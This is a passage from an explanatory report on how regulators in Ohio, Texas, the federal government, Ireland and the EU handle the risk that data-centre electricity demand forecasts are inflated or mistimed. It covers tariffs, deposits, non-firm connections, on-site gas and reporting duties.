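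Bankruptcy is a bigger gap. In the example, the collateral is $920 million, half of the $1.84 billion in minimum charges over twelve years. If the customer failed on its first day of service, the collateral would cover 38% of the $2.4 billion network cost, and the utility would have to find another customer for the capacity or charge the rest to its other customers. The tariff also covers only network costs. AEP Ohio doesn't own power stations, so its customers remain exposed to the PJM capacity prices described earlier.

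The best evidence that the tariff had an effect is that AEP Ohio had about 30 GW of data-centre enquiries before it and about 13 GW of requests soon after it took effect. Many speculative developers probably dropped out, but some real projects may have gone elsewhere. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio’s Competitive Edge* (2026), a briefing from a free-market think tank, warns that the tariff's terms will push investment to other states.

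The largest developers don't seem to have been deterred. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reported in October that AEP's contracted large loads across all its states had risen by 22% to 84 GW, mainly because of one 10.4 GW data centre in Ohio. That is 57% of the grid connections that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects all American data centres to need in 2030, so either much of the load is due after 2030 or some of it will never appear. A signed contract is better evidence of demand than a request, but planners still can't count on all of the contracted load.

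The commission has since added to the tariff. In April 2026 it approved a minimum monthly charge for new data centres, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026) reports that an August order requires data centres to notify AEP Ohio before they increase their electricity use. Giving notice costs a developer almost nothing and addresses a different error, where a forecast predicts the right total demand but in the wrong year.

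### Deposits and duplicate requests in Texas

Texas legislators acted to address weak connection requests before they reach a demand forecast. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, directs the state's utility commission to set connection standards for sites above 75 MW. One aim is to keep other customers from paying for stranded infrastructure, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*.

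The law requires a developer to tell its utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. In the earlier example of a developer with two alternative sites, this disclosure lowers the expected peak from 420 MW to 273 MW. The requirement doesn't cover applications in other states, such as Ohio or Georgia. Planners elsewhere also can't easily use the disclosures, because the bill makes customer-specific information confidential (Texas Legislature, 2025).

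The commission published a draft of the detailed standards on 12 March 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. Particle.news' *Texas Regulators Propose Strict Interconnection Rules for 75‑MW‑Plus Power Users* gives the proposed charges, which may differ in the final rule. Developers would pay at least $100,000 for a study of a site below 250 MW and $300,000 for a larger one. They would also have to post security of $50,000 per megawatt and show that they control the site.

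The $20 million security deposit for a 400 MW site is a serious obstacle for a landowner hoping to resell a power allocation. But the chips for such a site cost around $5 billion, so a large technology company could post a deposit at a second location for 0.4% of that. Deposits are therefore likely to be better at removing poorly funded developers than at removing duplicate requests from wealthy ones.

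Requests more than doubled between November 2025 and June 2026, while the commission was working on the detailed rules, so the law alone didn't slow them. The first fair test will be how many developers pay to stay in the queue.

### Federal rules on cost and connection

Minimum payments in one state can't fully protect customers in another. Utilities share the cost of regional transmission lines, so if the data centres that a new line was built for never open, they all still pay for it. The Kansas utility commission told FERC that its own minimum-payment plan can't prevent this.

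On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. FERC says the orders leave retail prices and the choice of power stations to the states. The law firm White & Case notes that the orders don't cover the main Texas grid, which is largely outside federal authority, and that FERC has yet to decide what to do in regions without a grid operator.

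The order to PJM contains a federal version of the Ohio approach. FERC preliminarily found that buyers of transmission service for sites of 50 MW or more should sign a cost recovery agreement. The buyer would commit to a minimum contribution to transmission costs, even if the load fell short or never appeared, and would back that commitment with financial security. FERC would base the minimum on the megawatts requested, so an inflated request would cost more. FERC is open to other methods, including ones that allow for load that grows slowly.

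Five grid operators filed proposals for connecting large loads in November 2026, according to Patel's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026). PJM wants to study new power stations and large loads together, in one year instead of two, and to require financial commitments earlier. It would also give states data on the costs that data centres cause, so that states can decide whom to bill. None of this was in force in PJM at the start of December 2026. PJM has asked FERC to rule within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026).

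Miller (2026), writing for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the plan would slow both new generation and customer connections. The risk is plausible because a combined study includes more projects, and one withdrawal can change the results for the others. PJM responds that earlier payments will leave fewer projects to withdraw.

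### Non-firm connections

A customer with a firm connection may draw its full power at any time, while the grid operator can cut power to a non-firm customer at agreed times. FERC has approved part of a framework for PJM that includes several such services, initially for data centres that share a site with a power station. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026) and Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers* describe the terms.

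| Service | What the customer may draw | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Interim non-firm | Up to its full request, when the grid has room | Ends when the upgrades for firm service are ready |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed number of megawatts at any time | PJM has no duty to supply more; minimum term of one year |
| Non-firm contract demand | Power only when the grid has room | Customer pays as needed |

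An "anti-toggling" rule stops customers from switching between firm and non-firm service to exploit conditions in the capacity market. Without it, a data centre could choose non-firm service when that lowered its bill and return to firm service when supplies ran short.

Suppose a developer wants 400 MW at a substation with 250 MW to spare. With interim service, the developer can open the data centre now and accept power cuts until new lines are ready. This shortens the wait, but the utility still builds for 400 MW and may build too much. With permanent service, the developer takes 250 MW of firm contract demand and covers the rest with batteries or generators, so the utility doesn't need to build the lines. This guards against both delay and overbuilding.

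FERC has asked PJM why flexible sites without their own power station shouldn't have the same choices. In June 2026, it also approved a conditional service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). Texas offers a similar option to customers who let the grid operator cut their use when local lines are full, as the American Public Power Association explains. These arrangements are all too recent to show how often cuts will happen or whether customers will comply.

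A shortage of generation is legally harder to manage than a shortage of lines. PJM had proposed that, in a shortage, it would first cut power to large loads that hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on 9 October because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). So a planner in PJM can't yet assume that new data centres will lose power first when generation runs short.

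### On-site gas

Some developers respond to slow grid connections by building their own gas-fired power stations. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas could power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Its satellite tracking shows that around a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building.

A site without a grid connection can't draw backup power from the grid when a generator fails or the load jumps. The IEA finds that such a site needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, so a 500 MW data centre would need 650 to 850 MW of capacity. If all of the 15 to 27 GW had to meet that standard, it would supply only about 9 to 21 GW of load.

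The developer pays for this spare capacity, which protects other customers from the cost of over-building but makes the power expensive. Turbines are also scarce, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation is necessarily faster for data centres at scale. Most developers still prefer to connect to the grid.

Some projects combine the two. *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* (Howland, 2026) describes a planned site that pairs roughly 10 GW of data centres with about 10.2 GW of gas plant and new high-voltage lines. The gas capacity exceeds the data centres' by about 2%, far less than the IEA considers necessary for a site that runs only on its own power, so the project will presumably rely on the grid for backup. AEP Ohio's tariff covers this case. A customer that uses its own generator to reduce its contracted capacity must install equipment that cuts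 its load instantly if the generator stops.

On-site power plants also make demand harder to forecast. In Texas, a site with no grid connection generally falls outside the grid operator's process, so it drops out of the queue. If its owner later requests a connection, that can add hundreds of megawatts of demand at a substation with little warning.

### Ireland's approach

Data centres already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and for several years the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, set conditions under which new data centres could connect again. A large new data centre has to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the capacity it requests and takes part in the wholesale electricity market. Over time, it also has to cover at least 80% of its annual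 use with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland.

The Irish rule mainly addresses the risk of too little supply. It also limits the damage if demand falls short, because a power station that sells into the market can supply other customers when the data centre beside it is half empty. An American data centre's private on-site generator may have no way to sell its surplus. The disadvantage of the Irish approach is that the power station adds to the developer's costs and depends on the same scarce turbines and batteries. It is too early to say how many developers will accept those terms.

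### Who supports these rules, and who objects

Consumer advocates generally favour minimum payments. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents households, backed the AEP Ohio tariff. Ratepayer advocates claimed the tariff as a victory (Zuckerman, 2025, *Data centers, not Ohioans, to pay grid upgrade costs*). They argue mainly that data centres don't cover their own costs. A Cornell University study of four American grids estimates that data centres paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025 (reported in Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). The study found that the burden was heaviest on lower-income and rural households.

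Utilities also like long contracts, which let them invest with less risk. AEP Ohio helped negotiate its own tariff, and AEP has raised its investment plan by 30%.

Data-centre companies want fast connections and accept that they should pay for the equipment they need, but many object to how much risk the contracts put on them. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, opposed the Ohio tariff, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*. Opponents reasonably argue that a twelve-year commitment is long when a server lasts about five years, and that smaller companies will struggle to provide the collateral. Five large operators have separately agreed to help Ohio households with their bills. *Data centers donate to AEP Ohio bills fund* (Donaldson, 2026) puts the total at $18 million, while *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026) puts it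 at $8.4 million, enough for about 21,000 people. Both sums are small compared with the costs in the Cornell study.

Local opponents often want the data centre built elsewhere, which a better contract doesn't achieve. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Arshad. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already organised, so the result overstates national hostility. A summer survey by the University of Pennsylvania is a better guide to national opinion. It found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area. Reasons include higher electricity bills and water use. On-site gas generation may make matters worse for neighbours by adding a power station.

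A local vote against a data centre can immediately cut the demand planners expect from it in that area to zero. National demand may hardly change, because the developer can install the same chips in another county.

### Reporting duties and the data planners lack

European Union rules from 2024 require operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report annually to a European database. The reported data include installed IT power, total energy use, energy used by computing equipment and water use. The public sees only national and EU-wide totals. Reporting in the first round was far from complete.

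The scheme addresses errors in the starting point of a forecast because it replaces estimates of annual energy use with readings. It is much less useful for sizing a substation, which depends on peak demand. Suppose a site reports 20 MW of installed IT power and 88 GWh of computing energy for the year. Its average draw is about 10 MW, but its peak could be 11 MW or 19 MW. The scheme also doesn't require operators to report AI separately from other computing.

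The most valuable addition would be each site's measured peak as a share of the power it reserved, for every year since it opened. Utilities already have this information because they meter every large customer. If similar sites peak at 50% of their reservations, the expected peak for a new 400 MW request would be 200 MW; if they peak at 80%, it would be 320 MW. The yearly figures would also show how quickly demand grows at each site, an effect that can't be separated from cancellation in the Texas discounts.

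Load factor would come next, because a forecaster needs it to turn annual energy use into a peak.

Knowing how servers split their time between training, live inference, batch jobs and idling would mostly help with longer forecasts, and would be of little use to an engineer sizing one transformer. It would show how much load could wait during a shortage and whether AI agents are flattening the daily cycle of demand. It would also help establish how much power idle servers draw, which is one of the largest uncertainties in the American forecast for 2030.

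Companies have understandable reasons to keep such figures private. Epoch AI estimated how many chips OpenAI had from little more than its capacity in gigawatts, and a rival could do the same. News of a planned site can raise land prices, attract competitors for the same grid capacity and give opponents time to organise. Colocation companies often can't report how work is divided because they don't know what their tenants run.

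Regulators can avoid some of these objections by publishing totals. FERC is considering whether PJM should post the amount of proposed large load in each pricing zone, along with the upgrades it requires and their estimated cost. Totals don't protect a company that owns the only large data centre in a zone, but delaying publication might. A rival learns little from a two-year-old peak reading if the company doubles its capacity every year, but the reading is as useful as a recent one to someone measuring how new sites fill up.
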